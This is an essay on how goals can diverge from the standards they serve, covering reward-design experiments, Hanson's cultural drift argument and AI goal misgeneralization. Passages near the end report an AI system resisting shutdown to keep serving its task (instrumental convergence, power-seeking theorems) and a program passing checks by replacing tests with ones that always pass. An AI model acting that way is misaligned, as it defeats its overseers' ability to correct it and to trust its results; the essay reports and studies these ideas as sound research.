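*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes agents whose food is in two boxes. After opening a closed box, an agent must eat at the next step, while the box is half-open, or the food escapes. In one version, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and food is available throughout. In the other, it lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000.

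When the food came late, the best reward function penalized hungry agents by 0.05 at most steps but by only 0.01 while a box was half-open. The agents therefore spent the first half of their lives playing with empty boxes, and could eat efficiently as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then. When there was food from the start, the best reward function gave hungry agents a positive reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box. So the best goal differed between the two versions, though *F* counted meals in both.

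The time span matters a great deal. After 10,000 steps without food, every agent has a score of zero. Scoring the agents only up to that point would not separate those whose play was about to help them get food from those that had learned nothing useful.

Another experiment produced a larger difference. A worm lies at the end of one of three corridors, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can't see a worm until it reaches it. It plans as if worms were likely to be where it found them before, but the next worm is never where it ate the last one. The table gives the average number of worms agents ate in 10,000 steps.

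| Reward function | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 1.09 |
| No reward, so the agent moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best found, with rewards for eating and novelty | 408.7 |

The best reward function gave almost seven times as much weight to doing something the agent had not done recently as to eating. An agent whose only goal was what *F* measured usually got stuck, and did far worse than an agent with no goal. So a goal that differs from the standard can serve it much better than a copy of the standard would.

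This helps to explain why people inherited a liking for food and sex rather than a wish for descendants. Singh and colleagues quote an argument by Samuelson and Swinkels that a wish for as many descendants as possible would do best in someone who fully understood the world. For anyone else, valuing things like eating for their own sake is useful. Yudkowsky's observation that people don't pursue fitness is not evidence that evolution did a bad job, because people who had pursued it directly might have left fewer descendants.

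### How long the agent lives

Jonathan Sorg, one of the researchers on the longer paper, studied the length of an agent's life separately in his doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011). He put a learning agent in a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm scores 0.04 and eating a fish scores 1. But to catch a fish, the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn.

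Sorg searched for the best reward function for lives of 1,000 to 50,000 steps:

| Length of life | Best reward for eating worms | Best reward for eating fish |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 steps | Slightly positive | None |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 or more | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |

In the middle range, an agent has time to learn to fish but too little time left afterwards to make learning worthwhile. It does best if it hates fish, even though *F* values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. The best goal therefore ranks the two foods in the opposite order to *F*.

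An agent that will live for 26,000 steps does best if it loves fish and dislikes worms. With half as long to live, an agent with those preferences does much worse than one that simply eats worms.

Agents that preferred fish, in line with the measure of success, needed longer lives before fishing was worth learning. Even after Sorg had adjusted their rewards to help them explore, they did better by eating worms unless they lived for about 40,000 steps. Agents that acted at random more often also needed longer lives before the best reward function favoured fish, because they were more likely to eat the worm on the way.

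Sorg points out that a life of 25,000 steps can be described in two equivalent ways. The world may change at that point so that the agent can no longer score, or the designer may stop counting the score. The first description puts the limit in the environment and the second puts it in the designer's standard, but the agent's behaviour and score are the same in both. So even when nobody disputes the facts, there is not always a single answer to whether a goal is maladaptive relative to its environment or to somebody's standard.

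### What the learner can't do

The agents that benefited from a goal unlike the standard all either had too little time to learn or planned with an inaccurate model of the world. Sorg argues that such goals help by making up for the agent's limits, and he tested this by varying how many steps ahead an agent could plan.

He used the three corridors again, but let the agent see the worm. An agent never has to look more than eight steps ahead to plan a route to a meal, so if it can look that far, rewarding only eating works as well as any other reward function. An agent that can't look ahead at all moves at random whatever its reward function. Between those extremes, adding a reward for novelty helped, because it kept the agent exploring when the worm was too far away to plan for. In some cases it helped at least as much as planning two steps further.

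Another agent lived in a world with a dark room covering two squares that it could not tell apart. When it was rewarded only for eating, it kept going in and out on the same side, expecting that it would sometimes come out on the other, and ate about 14 worms per thousand steps. The best reward function punished it for being in places where its predictions often failed, so it learned to walk around the room and ate about 90 worms per thousand steps. An agent whose senses worked in the dark would gain nothing from that aversion.

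As a human parallel, Sorg mentions that many people remain afraid of a snake after being told it is harmless. People can mistake a dangerous snake for a harmless one, and the mistake can kill them, so fearing all snakes may serve them better than fearing only the dangerous ones. Whether such a fear is maladaptive depends on how well the person can tell snakes apart, as well as on which snakes live nearby.

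According to Sorg, no goal would serve an agent without limits better than the standard itself. This holds because his worlds respond only to what an agent does. In the market with two firms, a firm's rival also responded to what the firm wanted, so even a firm that calculated perfectly could earn more by pursuing a goal other than profit.

A goal that would help a weaker agent can be disastrous for a capable one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when a reward function rewards a means as well as the end it serves. Suppose an agent waits at home for 98 steps on average, passes through an unpleasant place where its reward is −1, collects a prize worth 20 and returns home. Each round takes 100 steps on average and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer, knowing that the unpleasant place leads to the prize, changes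 the reward there to 1. The agent can then earn 1 per step by staying there for good, but only 0.21 per step by continuing its rounds. It stays, and by the designer's standard it loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means with ends has this effect in such a world if the prize is large enough and the wait is long enough. The thirst penalty also rewarded a means, but Singh and colleagues found its size by testing thousands of alternatives, and it was small enough that the agents still left the water to eat. The agents with too large a thirst penalty failed in much the same way as this one.

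### Rewards that evolve through births and deaths

In all these experiments, a researcher calculates *F* and picks the winner. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) removed that step. Their simulated agents gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and staying alive. Agents with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Each child inherits its parent's rewards for eating and moving, with small random changes, but has to learn from scratch how to behave.

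The rewards started close to zero. After 300 to 400 generations, the reward for eating was almost always positive in all five runs, and usually large. The reward for moving became slightly negative, which saves energy, in three runs, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a strong reward for moving gets newborn agents to explore before they have found any food, though it may make adults waste energy. The same goal could then be adaptive early in life and maladaptive later. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for this by evolving rewards whose weights change as the agent develops.

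The environment affected which rewards evolved. With the same food supply in a smaller space, food was so easy to find that the reward for eating rarely became large. When the food kept moving from corner to corner, the reward for moving was mostly negative in all five runs.

In another set of runs, some of the food was poisonous, and eating it reduced an agent's energy. Most of these populations still evolved a positive reward for eating it. They survived because they valued ordinary food more. The reward for eating poison was not the best possible as measured by energy, but it did too little harm for selection to remove it. So a goal's survival through many generations of selection does not show that it is better than the alternatives.

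Selection may also have no fixed best goal to move towards. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that when agents evolve together, each one's behaviour affects the fitness of the others. The best reward function for each agent therefore keeps changing as they learn. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) simulates such a case, in which predator and prey populations both rise and fall.

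### Changing or removing the standard

We can score the hungry and thirsty agents again with a different *F*, leaving the agents, their worlds and their behavior unchanged. Suppose *F* now counts the steps an agent spends free of thirst instead of the steps it spends free of hunger. The reward functions that kept agents beside the water now score highest. The former winner falls to somewhere in the middle, according to the results that Singh and colleagues give for time spent free of thirst.

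If *F* gives every life the same score, all the reward functions tie, and none is maladaptive. The environment still determines what happens to each agent, but it does not make any of those outcomes better than another.

A theorem about behaviour supports the same point. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider agents that follow a policy, a fixed rule for what to do in each situation. With three situations and two possible actions in each, there are eight policies. Harwood and colleagues prove that, under any standard that scores at least two of the situations differently, each policy is the single best one in exactly an eighth of all possible worlds.

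The proof starts with a world in which one policy is best and compares that policy with any other. Wherever the two choose different actions, the proof swaps the effects of those actions. The other policy now produces exactly the results that the best one did before, so it is best in the altered world. Every world in which one policy is best is therefore paired with a world in which the other is best.

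The theorem implies that a policy is good or bad only relative to a world, even when everyone agrees on the standard. It doesn't imply that all policies are equally promising in practice, because real environments are not a fair sample of all possible worlds. If the standard scores all situations alike, the eight policies tie in every world.

In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) try to do without a preset task. They evolve reward functions in several simulated worlds. In one, an agent at a card table can draw, play and discard cards, but there is no game to win. They pair each reward function with an agent that has learned from it. The pair survives if its agent scores at least as high on that reward function as every other agent in the population, and higher than an agent that acts at random.

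Under this rule, it doesn't matter whether a reward function is for hoarding cards or for throwing them away. But the rule is still a standard, because it favours goals that an agent can learn to achieve in the time available and that no agent with a different goal achieves better. To find out whether the resulting skills were useful for anything else, Bolouri and colleagues tested them on ten tasks they had chosen before the evolution began, each of which added another standard.

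### Who chooses the standard

One objection is that the experimenter makes *F* up. Singh and colleagues scored their agents by meals eaten, as a stand-in for reproductive success, and say they could equally have counted offspring. Sorg takes the designer's goals as given. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses essentially the same formula to search for reward functions with language models, with *F* supplied by either the user or an automatic procedure. None of these researchers claim to find out which *F* is right.

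The objection is sound, but it does not make the results arbitrary, because someone who has chosen *F*, the worlds and the learner can't also choose which reward function wins. Nobody running the corridor experiment could have made the reward given only for eating rank first just by preferring it. Hanson's reader who judged values by their surroundings had, in effect, not specified *F*.

Someone has to choose *F*, even if biology can fully explain an animal's drives. Some theories of motivation derive rewards from the body's need to keep variables such as temperature within safe limits, which is close to how Ashby defined survival. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) objects that these theories still rely on evolution to explain where the limits and drives came from. A biologist with a complete explanation of that kind would know why an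 animal's body maintains a certain temperature, but would still have to choose whether to score the animal's life by its temperature, its offspring or its comfort.

*F* also doesn't motivate the agent it scores. The best of the hungry and thirsty agents drinks because thirst lowers its reward by 0.04, not because drinking will let it eat more over its lifetime. Even if it understood that its judges count only meals, its reward function would not change, and nothing in the formula would give it a reason to care about the score.

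## Whether a threat to survival gives the holder a reason to change the goal

Unlike the agents in those simulations, which never found out their scores, people can learn that one of their goals is likely to leave them with few descendants, or their culture with few members. They then have to decide whether to care. Robin Hanson thinks most people have a reason to care, even if they have never valued fitness.

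### How shared values drift

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson compares keeping a culture healthy with keeping a car on a winding road. A driver who sees clearly, steers promptly and keeps her speed down will stay on the road, but if enough of these conditions get worse, the car will leave it. Hanson thinks natural selection has kept cultures healthy by acting on the behaviour people copy from one another. For this to work, there must be many different cultures, the bad ones must fail fairly quickly, and neither the cultures' surroundings nor their values can change too fast.

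By "culture" Hanson means only what a person can't easily change alone. A firm can try a new accounting method, and other firms will copy it if it works. But a couple who want to marry at eighteen where everyone else waits until thirty will face their families' disapproval. Hanson worries about the evolution of norms and of the signs of status people use to decide whom to admire, but not about the evolution of technology and business practices.

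How common a harmful norm becomes depends on how often cultures acquire it and how often those with it collapse. Suppose that in each generation 1% of healthy cultures acquire the norm, while 20% of the cultures that already have it collapse and healthy neighbours replace them. The share of cultures with the norm will settle at about 5%, where as many acquire it as lose it. If instead 5% acquire it and only 1% of those with it collapse, the share will settle at about 83%. If there is only one culture and it collapses, no neighbour can replace it.

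Hanson believes that the world has moved a long way in this direction. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease often destroyed those that did badly. States forced them into a few hundred national cultures, which have since largely merged into one that elites share around the world. For over a century the world economy has taken less than twenty years to double, while the most admired people in this shared culture have been activists who change its norms for reasons mostly unrelated to whether it will last. Cultures now rarely die. The main pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect. Hanson calls the resulting change cultural drift. Some of it is aimless, and some, he suspects, is a return to the habits of foragers, with more leisure and travel, and less work,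 religion and childbearing.

Falling birth rates are his best evidence. He also mentions mental illness, drug addiction and overspending on medicine, but each has many possible causes, and he doesn't show that any of the three makes a culture less likely to last.

Hanson's forecast is less well supported. The Amish and the Haredim, two religious groups that keep largely to themselves, have been doubling about every twenty years, and Hanson says they will dominate the world if this continues. At that rate, a group of 400,000, about the number of Amish in North America, would grow to 13 billion in 300 years. If more of its children left and it grew by only half every twenty years, it would reach about 175 million. Hanson admits that the projection is naive but thinks it more likely than any other specific scenario. He may be right, but the result depends so much on the growth rate that the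 forecast is a poor guide to the world in three centuries.

Hanson also expects innovation to stop as the population shrinks. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a mostly sympathetic essay written after an interview with him, considers this the weakest part of his case. Hanson relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says his results are not a forecast. The anthropologist Robert Boyd thinks scientific institutions have made progress depend less on the number of people, and would be more worried if there were only 100,000 of us. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the economics. He accepts that cheap AI with human abilities could replace the missing people, but doubts it will come in time. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* considers that doubt too pessimistic, and the recent pace of AI progress supports the essay's view.

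### How people come to copy harmful values

Weak selection explains why a harmful value might persist, but not how so many people come to hold it. Sripada and Stich (2004), in *Evolution, culture, and the irrationality of the emotions*, argue that people will often pick up such values even when their ways of learning work well. Sripada and Stich judge a value by its effect on the holder's inclusive fitness, which also counts the help she gives to relatives, in the environment where she actually lives. They acknowledge that judging by well-being, or by the environment in which a trait evolved, would sometimes give a different verdict.

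They describe two ways values can go wrong, one of which is inertia. An inborn fear of closed spaces may once have kept people out of deep caves, but it now keeps some people out of lifts and underground trains. Customs have inertia too. Where people live by herding and there are no police, a man who answers every insult with violence is less likely to lose his animals to thieves. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen think herders brought such a code of honour to the American South, and that it outlasted the herding.

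They tested this on northern and southern white male students at the University of Michigan. A large man working for the experimenters bumped into each student in a corridor and swore at him. Most of the southerners looked more angry than amused, while most of the northerners looked more amused. In a second experiment, saliva samples showed that the insult raised testosterone and cortisol, a stress hormone, much more in the southerners. Hardly any of their families could have herded animals in recent generations, so the experiments are good evidence that the code has lasted. But they did not measure whether following the code now gets anyone killed or keeps him from having children, so Sripada and Stich have to infer that it is maladaptive because the conditions that made it useful are gone.

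Sripada and Stich call the other kind of failure an "inevitable misfire". People and many other animals can come to loathe a food after being sick once, even if the sickness began hours after the meal. About 30% of Americans report such an aversion. Learning from a single illness is a sensible precaution against poison, but it puts many people off food that never harmed them. So this way of learning can be adaptive even when a particular aversion it produces is not.

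Copying goes wrong in a similar way. It is usually hard to tell which of a successful hunter's habits made him successful, so a beginner does well to copy most of them, even though some are useless or harmful. Doing what most people do also often helps, since a common local habit is likely to suit the place. Mathematical models by Boyd and his colleague Peter Richerson imply that selection can favour both kinds of copying even though they sometimes spread harmful habits. Conformity is least reliable when the environment changes fast, which is one of the conditions Hanson worries about.

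A food taboo may begin when an admired man falls ill after eating a certain fish and stops eating it. His admirers stop too, and once most of the village avoids the fish, everyone else follows. Eventually people think eating it is wrong, and the village can go without a nourishing food for generations because one man fell ill. Sripada and Stich admit that their evidence is mostly circumstantial, although their account fits the way taboos vary enormously between societies but little within each one. They expect copying to matter even more for values than for inventions, because a farmer can test a new seed for a season, but a norm is much harder to test.

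If they are right, Hanson's worry about status is well founded. His essay on Overcoming Bias says that a person's values include markers of whom to respect, and that she also uses these markers to choose whose values to adopt. When the markers change, people copy someone else, including any harmful habits that person has.

### Hanson's argument from the future

A reader might accept all this and still not mind, as long as her behaviour gets her what she wants. Hanson answers that "maladaptive lineages go away", and that anyone who hopes to achieve something through her descendants needs them to be there. Together with what he says in *The Biggest Innovations Are Adaptive*, his argument runs roughly as follows:

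1. Nobody will promote a goal in the distant future unless somebody then holds it.
2. Lineages whose behaviour is too maladaptive die out, and their goals die with them.
3. Therefore, anyone who wants her goals promoted in the distant future has a reason to keep her lineage adaptive enough to last.
4. If some of her present goals prevent this, she has a reason to replace them with more adaptive ones.

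The argument rests on whatever else the holder wants in the distant future, and it doesn't require her to value fitness for its own sake. Even someone who thinks a goal can be faulted only by reference to another goal can therefore accept it.

A goal can stay achieved after people stop promoting it, though. The people who eradicated smallpox wanted nobody to catch it again. If the virus stays out of circulation, they will get what they wanted even if nobody in 2300 remembers them or thinks about smallpox. Hanson's point applies to goals that need constant attention, such as keeping a language alive.

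A goal can also outlive the family that held it. Catholic monasteries, for example, have recruited other people's children for some 1,500 years. The Shakers, however, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members in the United States in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful, which fits the second premise well. One of Hanson's readers argued that modern liberal culture also lasts by recruiting, since it has few children but is very good at winning over people from elsewhere. Hanson replied that it has already used up much of the supply of potential converts. He may be right about the distant future, but the supply will last as long as some groups have many children and cannot keep them all.

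Goals can also disappear without their holders dying out. Another reader gave the example of slavery, which they said became unacceptable with few deaths. That understates the deaths in the American Civil War, but it was laws, wars and arguments that changed what people wanted or could have. Having too few children was not generally why slaveholders stopped wanting slaves. So whether a goal lasts depends only partly on how many descendants it leaves its holders.

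The fourth line also doesn't follow from the third. A woman who wants her language to survive has a reason to want some of its speakers to have children. But if her sister has five children, she may do more for the language by staying childless and writing a good dictionary.

### People who do not want what selection favours

One reader asked why a man who doesn't want children should care that his life is going badly by the standard of inclusive fitness. People don't care about most objective standards, such as the height of a culture's tallest buildings.

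Hanson apparently replied that adaptation determined which cultures have existed and will determine which have descendants. The reader answered that the same is true of individuals and their genes, and that it doesn't explain why he should care about his own inclusive fitness. Hanson's side then argued that people care about everything else because their culture told them to, so anyone who wants to question their culture has to start from something outside it. Hanson wrote elsewhere that adaptation is the only robust and important thing he has found for this purpose.

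This may be a good reason to distrust one's values, but not to replace them with fitness. Suppose a woman learns that she values honesty only because her parents did. If that makes her doubt honesty, she should also doubt her wish to have a line of descendants, which came from her genes and upbringing. The reader with four children agreed that adaptiveness was one possible standard, but did not see why it was an especially natural one for a person trying to be unbiased. He suspected that it makes no sense to judge all of one's values at once without relying on any of them.

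On the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Agnes Callard suggested that values can't be tested as beliefs can, by asking whether they are true. Asking whether one's values lead to a flourishing life, for instance, assumes that one should want such a life. She thought a person can instead improve her values by coming to value more fully something she already cares about, after which other things are likely to fade into the background. A man who becomes absorbed in raising his daughter may stop caring about his rank at work without ever deciding that rank was worthless. Such a change doesn't require a threat to survival.

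### Whose drift and whose problem

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a post about a 2024 talk by Hanson, asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection is working as usual. Hanson urged his audience to look at culture from the outside, but the losses he described, a decline in innovation and a less liberal world, are losses to people who value innovation and liberty. The post therefore asks why he doesn't simply say that a culture with few children will give way to illiberal ones, and that this would be bad.

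Hanson could reply that liberals need to know that their way of life won't sustain itself, and that they can learn this from the outside view. That seems a fair defence, but their reason to heed this warning from biology would then come from their liberal values.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift* describes a circular problem in which people want to preserve the parts of their culture they hold sacred, but those parts may be preventing the culture from lasting. The Shakers could have had more members by allowing marriage, but a Shaker who saw celibacy as the whole point of the sect would not have thought that this saved it.

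One of Hanson's readers described a choice between having fewer descendants who share one's peculiar goals and having more who don't, and Hanson agreed that he had been trying to draw attention to such a trade-off. Suppose a community of 1,000 believers shrinks by a fifth in each generation, while 95% of believers' children keep its central goal. After five generations it has about 328 members, of whom about 254 still hold the goal. If it had relaxed its rules, it might have grown by a fifth in each generation, with only 60% of believers' children keeping the goal and nobody else taking it up. It would then have about 2,488 members, over seven times as many, but only about 193 would hold the goal, fewer than in the shrinking community.

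How well the goal survives depends on the growth rate multiplied by the share of children who keep the goal, which is 0.76 under the strict rules and 0.72 under the relaxed ones. If 70% of the children had kept the goal under the relaxed rules, the product would have been 0.84, and relaxing the rules would have been the better choice. So Hanson's argument can give a community a reason to change some of its goals only if enough of what it wanted to preserve survives the change.

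### Survival as the only goal

Hanson has also made the stronger claim that adaptation is a person's deepest value. If so, people who say they don't care about adaptation are mistaken about their own values.

A critic asked what the adaptation was to, or for. If somebody changes her tastes to gain status, her deeper value would seem to be status. Hanson answered that adaptation is "the tendency to be selected". The critic found this too vague, since cockroaches do best if the standard is number of offspring, while horseshoe crabs have done very well if it is how long a species lasts. Comparing different species is a little unfair, because biologists usually compare members of the same population. But the vagueness also matters for people, since a childless teacher may pass on her ideas to hundreds of pupils without passing on her genes.

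One person's genes may not even all benefit from the same thing. A man passes his X chromosome only to his daughters, so a gene on it would spread faster if he had more daughters, while a gene on his Y chromosome would spread faster if he had more sons. Another reader recalled that W. D. Hamilton, who worked out when selection favours helping relatives, began to see himself as a bundle of conflicting interests after studying such cases.

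Selection helps to explain why people have the goals they do, but that doesn't make it one of their goals. Gravity explains why rivers run downhill, yet a canoeist can rely on it all day without caring about it. If adaptation were everyone's deepest value, people everywhere would envy the Dutch sperm donor with hundreds of children.

Jamie Freestone, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar position from the opposite direction. He thinks that all goals are to some extent an illusion, but that if anything deserves the name, it is self-perpetuation. His example is a bacterium that releases a signalling substance. In open water the substance drifts away, but inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid, where the bacteria crowd together, it builds up until they glow. The light hides the squid's outline from predators below, and the squid feeds the bacteria sugar. Freestone holds that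 sensing the crowd and glowing, which look like goals, exist only because they help the bacteria perpetuate themselves. He thinks the same would be true of an AI system, because a machine that was supposed to make paperclips but did nothing to preserve itself would soon make none.

Freestone admits that part of this is a tautology, since whatever fails to last is soon gone. But he treats what a goal requires as if it were the goal. A chess player has to breathe to keep playing, but she isn't playing chess in order to breathe. His own example is an AI system that pursues some doomed task, destroys humanity and then shuts down because nobody is left to run the power stations. That system would have had a goal other than lasting, and might have achieved it.

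A guided missile destroys itself when it succeeds. Freestone could say that the missile's design lasts because armies order more missiles, much as the urge to sting lasts in honeybees although each worker that stings a mammal dies. That reasonably explains why missiles and stings exist, but what lasts is the design or the gene, while the individual missile or bee is destroyed.

### Survival as a means to other ends

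Hanson and his critics could both accept a more modest claim about survival and goals, which is that an agent can usually do more about whatever it wants while it exists. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would therefore tend to protect themselves, and Nick Bostrom developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". Freestone's example is an AI system whose only task is to manage somebody's diary. It can't do that once someone has switched it off, so a capable system might try to prevent this, even though it doesn't value its own existence. More electricity or better planning would also help it, as they would with almost any other task.

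In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this idea into a theorem. In a simple example, an agent can either be switched off or stay on and end up in one of three other states. The scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, each representing a different goal. Being switched off gets the top score in 6 of them, so the agent does best by staying on in the other 18. If it could reach nine states by staying on instead of three, staying on would be best for nine goals in ten.

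The theorem extends this to more complicated worlds. If one choice leaves open copies of all the outcomes that a second choice does, and more, then at least as many of the reshuffled goals favour the first choice as favour the second. Harwood and colleagues reshuffled worlds in a similar way, under a fixed standard, to prove that no policy is best in more worlds than any other. Turner and colleagues instead reshuffle goals within a fixed world.

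The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states and an agent that acts perfectly on its goal. The result about where the agent ends up also assumes that it cares as much about later rewards as about earlier ones. The most important limitation is that "most goals" means most of the reshuffled goals, counted equally, and parents, evolution and engineers do not give each of those goals an equal chance. If an engineer builds a machine whose main goal is to be switched off, it will still have a reason to be switched off, even though 18 of the 24 reshuffled goals would have given it a reason to stay on.

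Survival matters as a means to a final goal, but this seldom gives anybody a reason to drop the goal. Suppose a man wants only to climb as many cliffs as he can. If he climbs in all weathers, with a 1% chance of dying each time, he can expect about 100 climbs. If he climbs only on dry rock, which lowers the risk to 0.25%, he can expect about 400, ignoring old age. He therefore has a strong reason to stay home when it rains, but no reason to give up climbing for a safer hobby, since he would then do no more climbs.

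Most climbers want other things as well. If this one also wants to raise his son, the danger counts against climbing itself, since his death would end both. The rock and the weather determine how great the danger is, but his wish to raise his son makes it a reason to stop. A climber with no other goals could face the same danger without having that reason.

Suppose that a father pushes his daughter out of the path of a lorry and is killed. By Ashby's definition, which counts only the animal's own survival, the act is maladaptive. By the standard of fitness, it may well be adaptive, since his daughter carries half his genes and he might not have had many more children anyway. If she is adopted and unrelated to him, the same act lowers his fitness. He would do it in either case, because he wants her to live. Survival is useful for most goals, but he could achieve this one only by dying, and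 it would be odd to say that the threat to his life gave him a reason to care less about hers.

Some goals also have an end. A seriously ill woman travels against her doctor's advice to see a total eclipse, sees it, and dies a week later. Her goal required her to survive only until she had seen the eclipse, and it doesn't require any descendant to share it. Hanson's argument doesn't apply to her wish, because it concerns only people who want something in the distant future. Many of the things people care about most, such as a happy marriage or a good book, are over within a lifetime.

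Pursuing a goal can do lasting good even after everyone has abandoned it. Hanson advises people to look for innovations that will help their descendants whatever they want, because an improvement that serves only one goal loses its value when people abandon that goal. One of his readers objected that something useful for just fifty years may make people so much richer in that time that they are still better off five centuries later. Almost nobody now wishes to honour Athena, but tourists still climb the Acropolis to see the temple the ancient Greeks built for her.

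### The genes' interests and the person's

The psychologist Keith Stanovich draws nearly the opposite lesson from evolution. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), he uses Daniel Dennett's story of a man who wants to live to see a distant century. The man has himself frozen in a capsule and builds a robot to carry it, find energy and avoid danger. He can't foresee what the robot will encounter, so he gives it general goals and the ability to form new ones. After a few hundred years, the robot may have goals that do the man no good.

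In this story, people are the robots and their genes are the passengers. Stanovich points out that what helps a person's genes to spread usually helps her too, but not always. Exceptions include a craving for sugar and a wish for more children than would make her happy. When what spreads her genes is bad for her, he thinks she should do what is good for her. He criticises writers who call behaviour rational because it helped genes to spread, since he thinks rationality concerns whether people get what they want. On this view, contraception is a success, because it lets people get what they want from sex without the reproduction that the sex drive was selected for.

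Hanson and Stanovich agree more than this suggests. Stanovich doesn't think people should trust every goal they have, because an idea can spread without doing its holders any good. Some chain letters, for example, spread because they threaten bad luck to anyone who throws them away. He advises people to avoid ideas that would injure them, to be suspicious of any that forbid questions, and to prefer goals that leave them free to adopt many others later. Hanson would probably accept all of this. But Stanovich would then have a person ask whether a goal serves her life as a whole, whereas Hanson would have her ask whether the people who hold it will last.

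Stanovich's advice also gives survival some weight, because a dead person cannot adopt new goals. But the advice relies on a preference for keeping one's options open. The father in the road did not share that preference, and it isn't obvious that he should have.

### Doomed, unwise or bad

The claim that a goal will disappear is a prediction. Whether its holder has a reason to drop it depends on what else she wants or, if Parfit is right, on what is worth wanting. Whether the goal is bad is a separate question about its effects on her and other people. Hanson's word "maladaptive" best fits the prediction, but his readers often took it to mean that the holder has a reason to drop the goal or that the goal is bad, and words like "broken" encouraged those readings.

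The Shakers' wish to live without sex has, predictably, nearly disappeared. A Shaker who believed that she was doing God's will had no reason to give it up just because it was likely to die out, and it did her neighbours no harm. The wish to smoke has lasted for centuries, and new people acquire it every year, but a smoker who hopes to see her grandchildren grow up has a good reason to get rid of it.

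A goal can also last and suit its holder but still be vile. One of Hanson's readers observed that male mallards force females to mate, apparently to the males' reproductive advantage, and asked whether Hanson would recommend the same to men if it gave them that advantage too. We can condemn a rapist without knowing how many descendants he will have. For the same reason, it was good that the wish to own slaves nearly disappeared, and it would have been just as good if slaveholders had had more children than everyone else.

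Even someone who wants her culture to last may not do best by judging her goals by whether they help it last. Hanson says he admires the Amish, who are growing fast in number. The reader who brought up the mallards pointed out that the Amish would be appalled to adopt a practice just because it was adaptive. They have large families because they want children and believe that God does too. The simulated agents that pursued novelty found far more worms than those that sought only food, and a people who simply love children may likewise outlast a people who have them in order to survive.

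## Goals that AI systems carry from training into use

People can drop a goal that no longer suits them if they see a reason to. Engineers want to settle an AI system's goals before anyone uses it, but training rewards behaviour, and the same behaviour can serve different goals. Engineers may find out which goal a system has learned only when they use it in a new environment.

### Two early definitions

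Researchers call one form of this problem goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define it as an agent earning little reward in new conditions because it still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. They call the original reward function the "intended objective".

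In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2022) say that a system misgeneralizes if it does well in training but in new conditions acts as if it had a goal its designers did not intend, even though it is able to achieve the intended one. They count a system as able to do a task if a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do the task well. The system does not have to represent the unintended goal internally, as long as its behaviour fits that goal.

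Both definitions exclude systems that merely lose competence. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game, alongside a partner that always visited them in the right order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of competence. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept losing points, although it could observe the losses.

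Goal misgeneralization also differs from specification gaming, in which a system earns a lot of reward by doing something its designer did not want. Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, mentions a program that earns points when its code passes a set of tests, and can get them by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. The fault there lies in the reward function, whereas in goal misgeneralization the system may learn to pursue something else even when the reward function is exactly right.

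### Coins and keys

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level, gets past obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it as a test of whether agents can handle levels they have never seen, and described the goal as collecting "the single coin that lies at the end of the level". That description mentions both the coin and the end of the level, and nobody needs to say which one matters as long as the coin stays there.

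Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many such levels, giving 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. Then they put the coins in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

A repeat of the experiment shows why a success rate can mislead without a baseline. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. With the coins in random places, it got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent that ignored coins ran into them in 55.50%. The trained agent kept going when it passed a coin that lay off its path, and its lead of 3.63 percentage points may mean only that it was better at staying alive and not getting stuck.

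The agents could learn to seek coins: Langosco and colleagues found that the agents' behaviour improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. They suggest two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire skill, and some proxy must correlate with the reward during training but not afterwards. Even when both conditions are met, an agent may still learn the intended goal, depending largely on which goal is easier for that kind of system to learn.

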